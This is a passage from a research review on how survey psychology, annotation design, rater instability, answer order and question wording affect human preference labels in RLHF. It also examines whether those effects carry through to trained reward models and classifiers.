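Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject both explanations. They argue that most people hold conflicting considerations about most political issues and answer from whichever ones come to mind. In a Cold War experiment they cite, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who were first asked about letting American reporters into Russia. If these were votes for one AI answer over another, a reward model would learn to score that answer 0.5 points below the other from the first group's votes, and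 1.0 point above it from the second's. Calling either result biased requires a judgment about which considerations people should have had in mind.

Psychologists reached a similar view from studies of how people choose. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) notes that different ways of asking for a preference often give different answers, whereas a pan balance and a sliding scale will both show the same object to be heavier. In one experiment, people chose between two highway safety programs, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programs with one number missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. One explanation is that people choosing between options look for a good reason and settle on the most important attribute,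 while people filling in a number weigh one attribute against the other.

Economists spent years trying to eliminate preference reversals between choices and prices. Larger payoffs did not work, but two teams succeeded with markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. It is hard to say whether their participants discovered a preference or built one under pressure. Researchers say people "overprice" a bet when they price it above the amount they would choose to accept for it, but Slovic warns that using this word does not show that the choice is the true preference. Slovic applies the view that there is often no settled preference to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as those about careers and surgery. The view applies more naturally to answers about grief or politics than to answers about the boiling point of water.

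### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues bring these ideas to RLHF by sorting ratings into four types, each with its own test and remedy.

| Type | What the rater does | Test | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without any preference, because the task requires it | Repeat the same item later | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
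| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or does not read the answer | Reverse the order, and look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Check that it survives the other tests, fits related answers and predicts behavior | Train on it, and represent disagreement |

The examples come from people who scored the same AI answer more than once, on a scale of up to 100. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which is classed as a non-attitude. One rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This is classed as a constructed preference, since the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater was thinking about. An answer that only repeated the user's question received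 47 and 1 from the same person, who presumably did not read it properly when giving it 47.

The types are easier to define than to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such cases by hand, all of which had failed the same test, a repeat of identical content. The coder distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by whether they could think of a reasonable preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, which that criterion nearly guarantees. The classification illustrates the theory well, but it is weak evidence of how common each type is. In an abstract on the conference's website, Ghafouri and colleagues also make the milder claim that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination".

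The consistency tests don't detect when raters interpret the same question differently. Suppose 60 raters take "helpful" to mean informative and always choose answer A, while 40 take it to mean emotionally supportive and always choose B. Each rater gives the same answer on every repeat, in either order, and under every wording that keeps the word "helpful". The reward model learns a lead of 0.4 for A, just as it would if the raters had agreed on what "helpful" meant and disagreed about which answer was better.

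Repeating the item would distinguish this group from 100 raters who each choose A 60% of the time, because those raters would match their own earlier choice only 52% of the time. It would not show whether the 60 and the 40 have different values or read the word differently. Different values might justify a model that adapts to each user, while different readings call for a clearer instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion, or testing whether groups of raters who otherwise judge alike respond differently to particular items.

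### Raters who do not notice a switched choice

Wu tested how firmly raters hold to their choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset. For half of the pairs, Wu then showed participants the answer they had chosen and asked them for a reason. In four of these cases, Wu showed the rejected answer instead, labeled as the participant's own choice. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice such a switch, and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces.

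Participants objected on only 18 of the 200 switched trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their switches. One participant had chosen an explanation that the name Lucifer was linked to the planet Venus. The page then showed a different answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% probably overstates how thoroughly people were fooled. Language models coded the responses and counted a switch as detected only if the participant explicitly objected that this was not the answer they had selected. Someone who suspected a software error and kept quiet counted as blind. Language models also sorted the written reasons by content, with manual checks. In 21% of trials the reason matched the substitute, meaning the participant clearly defended the wrong answer. In 34.5% it matched the answer the participant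 had originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either.

The software recorded each choice before making the switch, so the switch did not affect the labels. A person can correctly judge which of two long sums is larger and forget a moment later which one it was. Wu's experiment shows that raters can easily lose track of their choices, and that asking for reasons afterwards is a poor way to check a label. It does not show that the labels were wrong, or that the same people would have chosen differently if asked again.

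Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, compared with about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. Both figures measure agreement between different people, so they reflect differences in taste as well as unstable judgment. They are also consistent with the noise view. If every pair had a better answer and each person independently picked it 67.5% of the time, two people would agree on about 56% of pairs, and a majority vote of 15 people would pick the better answer on about 92%.

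### How much a changed answer proves

A more direct test is to ask the same person the same question twice. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) repeated questions about policies or political candidates within a single survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer.

That figure does not show how many people lacked a preference. A person who chooses one option with probability p each time will change answers between two askings with probability 2p(1 − p). If everyone picks their favored option 87% of the time, 23% will change. If 46% of people choose by coin flip and the rest always give the same answer, 23% will also change. Asking a third time does not help, because the two populations would still produce identical results. The results differ only at the fourth answer, when 8% of the first population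 and 17% of the second would have chosen each option twice. Most preference datasets contain no repeats, so researchers can hardly use them to distinguish weak preferences from absent ones.

People also vary their answers when they know what they believe. Jenke and King told participants that one candidate had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote in four contests. Always voting for that candidate gives the best chance of being right, yet 45% of participants did not vote consistently. Across eight versions of the experiment, about half of participants did the same. Jenke and King conclude that much instability is ordinary human randomness, and that neither missing preferences nor bad questions explain most of it. The setup was artificial, and some people may have split their votes for reasons of their own.

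If raters behave similarly, a rater who is 75% confident in answer A will choose it about 75% of the time, and that split is a sensible record of the rater's confidence. The average of such answers is informative to a developer if the rating conditions bring to mind the same mix of considerations as real use of the system would, even though no single answer reports a fixed preference. If the rating page always emphasizes one consideration, the average will overstate it.

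People should choose more consistently when one answer is clearly better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a little evidence for this. Its participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the gap could be due to chance. Even when raters had first called an answer "much better", they did not prefer it again about a quarter of the time, although in some of those cases they may have called the pair a tie.

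People can be steadier when they judge a more concrete property. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a five-point scale to score how similar two answers were. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their scores never changed by more than one point. But they were judging similarity rather than preference, and a one-point change on a preference scale can turn a slight preference for one answer into a tie.

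Inattention explains part of the instability. In Jenke and King's surveys, people who spent about two seconds on a question were nearly as inconsistent as if they had chosen at random. Instability fell as they took longer, then leveled off at about 22% after ten seconds. A strict time limit had a similar effect. Raters comparing two long AI answers probably need more than ten seconds, so rushing could make their choices much less consistent. But because some instability remained even when people took longer, extra time alone probably won't make choices stable. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

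### What a developer would do differently

A developer who regards the effects as noise will shuffle the answers and buy more labels. One who regards them as shared biases will look for an outside standard to correct toward, such as factual accuracy. If there is often no settled preference, the developer first has to decide under what conditions a judgment should count. For a medical chatbot, that might mean asking raters to weigh accuracy, clarity and reassurance separately before choosing, because a quick overall choice may rest on whichever of the three stands out. Slovic quotes earlier work comparing people who design such procedures to architects, who build something defensible, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

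This gives the developer some responsibility for the values that result. Slovic discusses a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor who explains the options also helps to form the patient's preference, and must do so without dominating the patient. If a developer uses a rating guide to tell people to value caution, they will produce cautious preferences, and the developer cannot then cite those preferences as independent evidence that people want caution.

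Removing unstable answers is not neutral either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained only on pairs in which participants had called one option "much better", which gave a cleaner signal but left out the close cases. Ghafouri and colleagues found that excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts, because more consistent raters tended to see more harm. They do not know whether a reward model trained on the more consistent raters' judgments would be better.

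## How much wording, order and answer format move raters

Whether unstable answers harm a reward model depends on how far they shift and whether they shift in the same direction. Opposite shifts cancel out, so a study can find large changes in individual answers but almost none in the average. Some of the most striking published figures measure only changes in individual answers.

### Rewording the item

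Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in two public datasets. In PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), 1,500 people talked with language models, often about controversial or value-laden subjects, and scored the answers. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, participants rated up to four answers to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

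Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selecting pairs of prompts whose embeddings were close. They then compared the scores that the same person gave to both items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673).

Neither percentage measures the effect of wording. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts. Only 65 of those also had matching answers, and in only 44 of the 65 did both answers come from the same model. In more than half of the pairs, the rater had given different scores to different answers, as raters should. A robustness check found gaps of 15 points or more in 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs. Most of these are probably also different answers to one prompt, since a single opening message with four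 answers produces six such pairs.

The 44 exact repeats are better evidence of instability. Their scores differed by 35 points on average, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because they differed by at least 15, so the average does not show how often people contradicted themselves. The other answers on the screen may explain some of the differences. Someone might score a plain greeting 50 when the alternatives are equally plain, and 10 when one of them is much better.

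The PluriHarms figure rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of them differ in harm. In one pair, both prompts ask for a story about children tormenting a cat, but one asks for more graphic detail. People should score such prompts differently. About 106 of the 240 large gaps came from these four pairs and went in the direction the researchers considered correct.

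They judged the remaining three pairs to be equivalent. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons involving these pairs, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. The pairs behaved quite differently:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, wording A | Average harm score, wording B | Raters whose scores differed by over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
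| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of raters gave very different scores to the two prompts about reverse-engineering, yet the averages differed by only one point, as the noise view predicts. The reactor prompts are the only pair whose averages differed much, and even there 58% of raters gave the two prompts scores within 15 points of each other.

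The reactor prompts are also doubtful equivalents. Wording A asks how to override the controls and "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms". Wording B asks for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader without technical knowledge could reasonably take A for sabotage and B for reckless engineering. Similarly, only one of the reverse-engineering prompts specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how many of the large gaps would have appeared without rewording.

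Ghafouri and colleagues also asked 15 people to score two pairs of reworded harm prompts. The mean scores within a pair differed by 17.7 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for one of the two pairs. But only two participants (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with the reported means. The reported spread implies a difference of about 26 points for one pair. Even if two people had moved across the entire scale and the other 13 had all moved 14 points in the same direction, the difference would have been slightly smaller than that.

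All these comparisons of harm scores changed the wording of the prompt, which a reward model would see, so they do not show what happens when a developer rewords the question put to raters. The small survey included one such change, asking how much people "like" or "prefer" an answer, but its reported effect sizes are for the harm prompts.

Removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels, but this finding has even less to do with wording. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency separately for each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variance of the rater's scores on that theme by the variance they would expect if they grouped that rater's scores at random. Someone who gives mild privacy prompts 20 and serious ones 90 can therefore get a high ratio by making careful distinctions. The ratio also varied more between themes than between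 raters, which would happen if some themes contained a wider range of prompts.

Raters with a ratio below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. In simulated panels of five, 17 prompts changed their majority label when all five raters came from this group, and 11 did when all five came from the other group. Any two groups with averages this far apart would give some prompts near the cutoff of 50 different labels. The result is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but it does not mean that rewording would change nearly one label in five.

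### The order of questions and items

Experiments on hate-speech labeling give clearer estimates of average shifts because the researchers controlled the layout. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues summarize their 2022 experiment, in which people decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Putting the same two questions about the same tweets on separate screens instead of one changed the share of tweets that received each label by five to seven percentage points.

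The order of the two questions seems to matter less. For the 2024 study, Beck and colleagues reused labels from 908 Americans who had each used one of five screen layouts. In two of these layouts, people answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next. According to the published regression estimates, asking about hate speech first changed the rate of hate-speech labels by about one percentage point and the rate of offensive-language labels by less than one.

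In two other layouts, people answered one question for all 50 of their tweets and then went through the tweets again with the other question. The rate of offensive-language labels was about four points lower when the hate-speech question came first. Making 50 decisions about hate speech first may have raised people's standard for what counts as offensive. However, different people worked with each layout, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

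Beck and colleagues focused mainly on the order of the tweets. They estimate that people were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet in a batch as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive. They suggest that fatigue or boredom could be the cause and that longer sessions might produce larger effects, but they cannot test either idea with their data.

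The estimates are also less certain than one would expect from 44,550 labels. Each tweet appeared at the same position in its batch for everyone who labeled it, so only 60 different tweets appeared at any one position. If the early tweets happened to be slightly more offensive, the results would look the same. The decline was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of label and layout.

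A label can also depend on the item the annotator saw just before. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn examined correlations between successive labels in three crowdsourced datasets. Annotators could be more or less likely to use a label they had just used, and a low-quality item could raise or lower the score of the next one. Because the influence can go either way, presenting items in random order should turn much of it into noise.

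All of these people judged one text at a time, so the effects may not carry over to choices between two answers. If a rater becomes more lenient over a session, both answers in a pair benefit, and the choice between them need not change. Leniency matters more when developers build pairs from separate scores, because an answer scored late in a session could beat an equally good one scored early.

### Which answer comes first

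Measured position effects vary widely across comparisons of AI answers. Users of Copilot Arena, a code editor extension, picked the top suggestion 86% of the time. Paid raters who evaluate answers in detail seem much less affected.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five raters judge each pair of answers. The raters first scored each answer on helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. In the combined results, the second answer won 41.6% of the comparisons, the first won 36.5%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the second answer won 53% of the time, a log-odds advantage of about 0.13, compared with 1.8 in Copilot Arena. If the order of answers were random, an advantage of this size would shrink the learned score differences by less than 1%.

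Even this small advantage may not be a position effect. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The second answer also received the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3% of pairs against 33.9% for the first. This is consistent with the second answers being better, but the same raters gave those scores after seeing the answers in the same order, so the scores could contain the same bias. Separating the two explanations would require showing some pairs in both orders.

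*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of answer order in ten Indian languages by repeating 10% of its pairs, nearly 2,000 in all, with the answers swapped. Three people judged each pair on a smartphone, choosing one answer or a tie, and the majority decided. On average, more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. Some of the others would presumably have changed even without the swap, so answer order had only a small effect on these verdicts.

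But many of these pairs were probably easy to judge. The 30 models ranged from GPT-4o to small models that wrote Indian languages badly, and position has little effect when one answer is clearly better. Suppose coming first adds 0.8 to an answer's log-odds of winning, and one answer leads by 4 on the same scale before position is counted. That answer wins 99% of comparisons when it is first and 96% when it is second, so swapping the order rarely changes the result. Majority voting hides more of the effect, since changing one vote out of three often doesn't change the majority.

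Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, also tested people with both orders. They sampled 750 pairs of answers and counted how often someone chose the same position both times, and therefore a different answer. This happened in 20% of cases for the more affected position, compared with 32% for Vicuna, one of the AI models they tested as judges. A careful rater with clear preferences would score close to zero, and choosing at random would produce only about 25%, so the human figure is less reassuring than the comparison with Vicuna suggests. They give no human figure for the other position, so we can't tell how much of the 20% was bias. People may have stuck to the other position just as often, which would make them inconsistent but not biased toward either one, or almost never, which would mean that position alone determined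 about one choice in five.

### Cues, suggestions and examples

Telling raters what other people think appears to influence them more than changing the order does. In another part of their experiment, Koo and colleagues added a made-up statistic to the instructions, such as "85% believe that System Star is better." People's choices followed the statistic 47% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. With an irrelevant remark about one system, such as that it likes to eat oranges and apples, the figure was 35%. Developers can easily avoid the first influence by not showing raters how others voted.

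Suggestions from an AI system are harder to avoid when people review its work than when they start from scratch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, though the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each person checked ten suggestions, and the first three were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half.

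This early experience had no meaningful effect on how people handled the other seven suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference either. People's general attitudes toward AI mattered more, as those who viewed it favorably let more errors through.

In the experiment, a few early errors did not change how much people trusted later suggestions. Every participant saw a suggestion for every table, so the experiment could not measure how much the suggestions influenced their answers. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Without a group that worked unaided, we can't tell whether the suggestions misled them or the rules were too difficult.

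The answer format did have an effect. Half of the participants had to enter the right number whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and they marked fewer suggestions as wrong than the other half did. They missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so the two groups were about equally accurate (68% with the requirement, 66% without). A rating page could create a similar incentive if it required an explanation for "much better" but not for "slightly better". Wang et al. and Watts et al. both asked raters to justify their choice whichever answer they preferred, so the extra work did not favor either answer.

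Raters may also copy patterns from the examples in their instructions. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) lists the choice of these examples among the design decisions that can affect label quality. If every example of a good answer happens to be long, raters may conclude that the developer wants long answers. Shuffling the answers or hiring more raters would not remove this influence, because every rater reads the same examples. The size of the effect in preference data is unclear.

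### Comparing the sizes

The average shifts are easier to compare in points. For the two position effects below, the figure is how much more often an answer would win in the favored position than in the other, if both answers were equally good.

| What changed | What people judged | Average shift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Harm, from 0 to 100 | 0, 1 and 15 points | Ghafouri and colleagues |
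| One screen or two | Hate speech and offensive language | 5 to 7 percentage points | Beck and colleagues |
| First or last in a batch of 50 | Hate speech and offensive language | 3 to 4.5 percentage points | Beck and colleagues |
| First or second answer | Preference between two answers | About 7 percentage points, if position explains all of it | Wang and colleagues |
| Top or bottom suggestion | Preference between two code completions | About 72 percentage points | Copilot Arena |

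The harm scores cannot be compared directly with the other results, because converting a 15-point shift on a 100-point scale into a share of choices requires knowing how far apart the competing items were. Such a shift would also affect a choice between two answers only if it applied to one more than the other. If an alarming prompt makes every reply seem more harmful, a rater comparing two replies may still prefer the same one.

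Apart from Copilot Arena, the shifts in labels and choices are all below about eight percentage points. A small shift can still do more harm than a large one if it consistently favors one kind of answer. Copilot Arena's software randomizes the order, so its position effect does not favor any kind of answer on average. If the wording of the rating question shifted choices seven points toward warmer answers, random ordering would not cancel the shift. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used in earlier examples, that shift would raise a policy's share of warm answers from 50% to 94%.

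That seven-point shift is hypothetical. Of the influences examined here, only answer position and added cues were measured in people choosing between two AI answers. The estimates for screen layout, question order and place in a batch come from labels on single tweets, and the results on AI suggestions come from a task with objectively correct answers. None of these experiments changed the question put to people comparing two answers.

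Such an experiment would not need to be large. A developer could randomly assign raters to one of two versions of the question and compare how often each group chose the warmer or longer answer. With about 1,600 independent choices per version, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points. Wang and colleagues collected at least three judgments for most of their 7,118 pairs, so a project of that size could run the test with a fraction of its ordinary labeling.

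## Whether changes in collection show up in the trained model

A shift in the labels affects the trained model only if it correlates with some feature of the text. For example, a model can learn the effect of a screen layout that changes how raters label a recognizable kind of item, but not of one that changes their labels on a few random items. To find out whether a layout affects the model, researchers have to collect labels in more than one way and train a separate model on each set.

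### Five screen layouts, five classifiers

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this with 3,000 tweets and 917 American raters. Each rater answered questions about hate speech and offensive language in one of five layouts: both questions on one screen, the two questions on successive screens in either order, or a separate pass through the tweets for each question, again in either order. Beck and colleagues later reused the labels to study order effects.

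Three raters labeled each tweet in each layout. The share of hate-speech labels ranged from 26.8% on the single screen to 33.5% when raters answered the hate-speech question for every tweet first. Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, separately on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. The resulting classifiers labeled the other 750.

The table shows how well pairs of layouts agreed, first in their raters' majority labels and then in their classifiers' predictions. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

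| What was labeled | Agreement between raters' labels | Agreement between classifiers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, any two layouts | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Offensive language, any two layouts except the single screen | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Offensive language, the single screen and any other layout | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.75 |

The classifiers agreed with each other more than the raters had. This is probably partly because a classifier learns how people usually respond to a slur or an insult, and raters' odd decisions about single tweets mostly cancel out. All five classifiers also started from the same pretrained model, so they were likely to make some of the same mistakes.

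Agreement on yes-or-no predictions also hides differences in degree. If one classifier gives a tweet a 60% chance of being hateful and another gives it 70%, both predict yes and count as agreeing. Such differences matter for a reward model because training uses its scores directly. If 60% and 70% were the chances of one answer beating another, the two score gaps would differ by 0.44 points. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used in earlier examples, that difference would multiply the odds of the favored answer by more than 80.

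The last row of the table is an exception to the smoothing, because the single-screen classifier remained noticeably different from the other four on offensive language. Kern and colleagues suggest that some people who saw both options together ticked only one. The hate-speech button came first, so if this happened, the missing "offensive" labels would cluster on tweets that also contained hate speech, and a classifier could learn that pattern from the text. They also suggest that seeing the two categories side by side made people overthink the distinction. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

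No layout was repeated with a second group of raters, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between layouts came from the layouts themselves. Suppose half of all tweets are offensive and each rater independently gives a tweet its usual label 80% of the time. Two panels of three using the same layout would then reach an agreement of only about 0.63, the bottom of the range Kern and colleagues found between different layouts. With panels this small, ordinary variation between raters could account for much of the disagreement in the labels, and its disappearance in training would be weak evidence about the effect of layout.

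Other results suggest that the layouts had a modest effect on what the classifiers learned. When Kern and colleagues tested the classifiers on labels from all five layouts combined, their accuracy (averaged over the "yes" and "no" tweets) ranged only from 68% to 70% for hate speech and from 77% to 80% for offensive language. The classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on those from other layouts. By one of the study's two measures, the layout used to collect the test labels made a larger difference than the layout used to collect the training labels.

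All of this evidence concerns classifiers that judge one text at a time. If a layout makes raters more likely to call any text hateful, a classifier can learn to apply that label more often. A reward model trained on pairs of answers would learn nothing from a shift that raised the ratings of both answers equally, because the difference between them would stay the same.

### A different question about the same items

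Changing the question itself can have a clearer effect. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four simple sets of rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. They showed one group of people a rule and asked whether an item broke it. They asked another group only whether the item had each of three features that the rule prohibited, such as high sugar content in a meal. If someone said yes to any of the three, the researchers recorded that person's label for the item as a violation.

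People recorded more violations when answering the factual questions. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Balagopalan and colleagues collected judgments from 20 people per item under each question, for 2,000 items in each of the four settings, so one person's quirks should affect the results much less than in a comparison between panels of three people.

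This difference carried over to the models. In all four settings, models trained on the factual labels predicted more violations than human judges found when they applied the rule directly. Balagopalan and colleagues report that the loss in performance was comparable to or larger than the effect of choices that usually get more attention, such as dataset size.

The procedure for combining the factual answers probably explains some of the difference. Someone who wrongly ticks each feature 5% of the time will record a violation for 14% of innocent items. But people in the factual group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. This comparison also has a weakness, because people in the other group named features only after judging the item, as reasons for their verdict, so those who had found no violation had little reason to tick any.

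Missing context does not seem to fully explain the difference either. In a third condition, Balagopalan and colleagues told people answering the factual questions what the answers were for, such as deciding whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their answers still differed from those of people who applied the rule.

The experiment changed more than the wording, since "does this meal contain a lot of sugar?" and "does this meal break the rule?" ask for different judgments. Similarly, a developer collecting preference data might ask raters to score accuracy, tone and safety separately and then combine the scores with a formula, or ask which answer is better overall. On this evidence, models trained on these two kinds of label could differ consistently, even if every rater is careful.

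### Question wording in preference comparisons

In the most closely related experiments, researchers changed the question they asked people who were comparing two paths through a simple computer game, then learned a reward from the choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people first learned how a vehicle on a grid gains and loses points, then compared short stretches of driving. Because the researchers had set the scoring, they could check how well the learned reward matched it.

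People can sensibly judge a stretch of driving in at least two ways, by the points gained along the way or by how far the moves fell short of the best available ones. A path that picks up a coin but leads away from the goal looks good by the first standard and poor by the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues put a different question to each of three groups of nine people: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

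Both pointed questions moved choices slightly in the intended direction. The shift toward counting points was statistically significant, but the shift toward judging decisions was not. Even the significant result calls for some caution, because the test appears to have compared individual choices, and choices by the same person are not independent. In a group of nine, one or two unusual participants could strongly affect the result.

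Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then divided each group's choices into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward from each, and counted how often the reward led to nearly optimal driving. Both pointed questions produced good rewards more often than the neutral question when the learning method assumed the standard the question had encouraged. They judged this from graphs and did not test it for statistical significance.

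A second experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. This time neither pointed question moved choices significantly toward its intended standard. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had gained, but it significantly moved choices toward the standard of decision quality instead. Even so, the rewards learned from that group's choices were better than those learned from the control group's. The question about decision-making led to better rewards than the neutral question with larger training sets, and to equal or worse ones with smaller sets.

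These experiments show that changing a few words in the question can change a learned reward, and that the direction of the change can be hard to predict. They don't show how large the effect would be for language models. The questions worked by separating immediate results from good long-term decisions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this distinction largely disappears in most language-model training, which treats an answer as a single step. They also tried training people to use one standard and displaying calculated statistics beside each path, and these generally affected choices more than changing the question did.

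### Ratings against rankings

Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for a similar reversal in judgments of AI answers. Some raters scored single answers from 1 to 7, while others compared two answers and could call them equal. The researchers checked whether the answer with the higher score was also preferred in the direct comparison.

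The two methods gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs. In most of these, one method produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs. That is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner, compared with the half expected from random guessing.

The answer format may not be responsible for all of this. One group of 13 people gave the ratings and a different group of 13 made the comparisons, so the effect of the format can't be separated from differences in personal taste. Even within the comparison format, a fourth rater agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting cases where just one side called a tie as half an agreement. The pairs with conflicting results also tended to be closer in quality.

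The written explanations give some reason to think that people attend to different things when they compare answers than when they score them separately. For one pair of flawed answers, raters who compared them directly mostly chose the longer, more elaborate one, and one rater called the other answer "kind of boring in comparison". Raters who scored the answers separately gave the elaborate one a 2, because it broke so many instructions, and gave the other a 4. A reward model trained on the comparisons would learn to favor the elaborate answer, while one trained on the scores would learn to favor the other.

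Collecting enough human labels for training was too expensive, so Bansal and colleagues used judgments by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, instead. They trained one reward model on its ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and people judged these answers against those of a reference model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of the original language model.

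| How people judged the answers | Gain with reward model trained on ratings | Gain with reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Scoring each answer separately | 5 | 4.3 |

A developer who tested these systems with direct comparisons would conclude that training on comparisons works much better, but testing with separate scores would show no real difference. With 553 prompts, a gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance, and the gap of 5.9 points in the first row is only about twice its likely margin of random error, so the result is suggestive rather than firm.

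Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-3.5 judged the final answers, and again with a different type of reward model. These repetitions are weaker evidence than the human judgments because GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so a reward model trained on its comparisons had learned to predict the judgments used in the comparison test.

The two reward models had used different training formulas as well as different data, but one of the repetitions rules out the formulas as the explanation. Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preference pairs and trained both models with the same formula, and each model still did better than the other on the test that matched its kind of feedback. The model trained on comparisons won by 47.3% to 45% when GPT-3.5 compared answers, and lost by 42% to 46% when GPT-3.5 scored them.

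Developers can miss the effects of framing if they test a model with the same framing used to collect its training data. If raters prefer elaborate answers on a comparison page, the reward model learns to favor such answers, and raters in a later test on the same kind of page will also judge them to be better.

### Labels reversed at random

Other researchers start from existing preference data and damage it deliberately. They swap the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs, train a reward model on the result, and see how much worse it gets. The mathematics predicts a good deal of resilience. If raters choose answer A with probability q, and the researchers reverse a share p of the labels, A is recorded as the winner with probability

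q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

With 30% of labels reversed, an answer that raters prefer 90% of the time still wins 66% of the recorded comparisons, and its reward lead falls from 2.2 points to 0.66. An answer that they prefer 55% of the time wins 52%, and its lead falls from 0.2 to 0.08. The preferred answer stays ahead until half the labels are reversed. Given enough data, a reward model would therefore learn smaller gaps but rank the answers in the same order.

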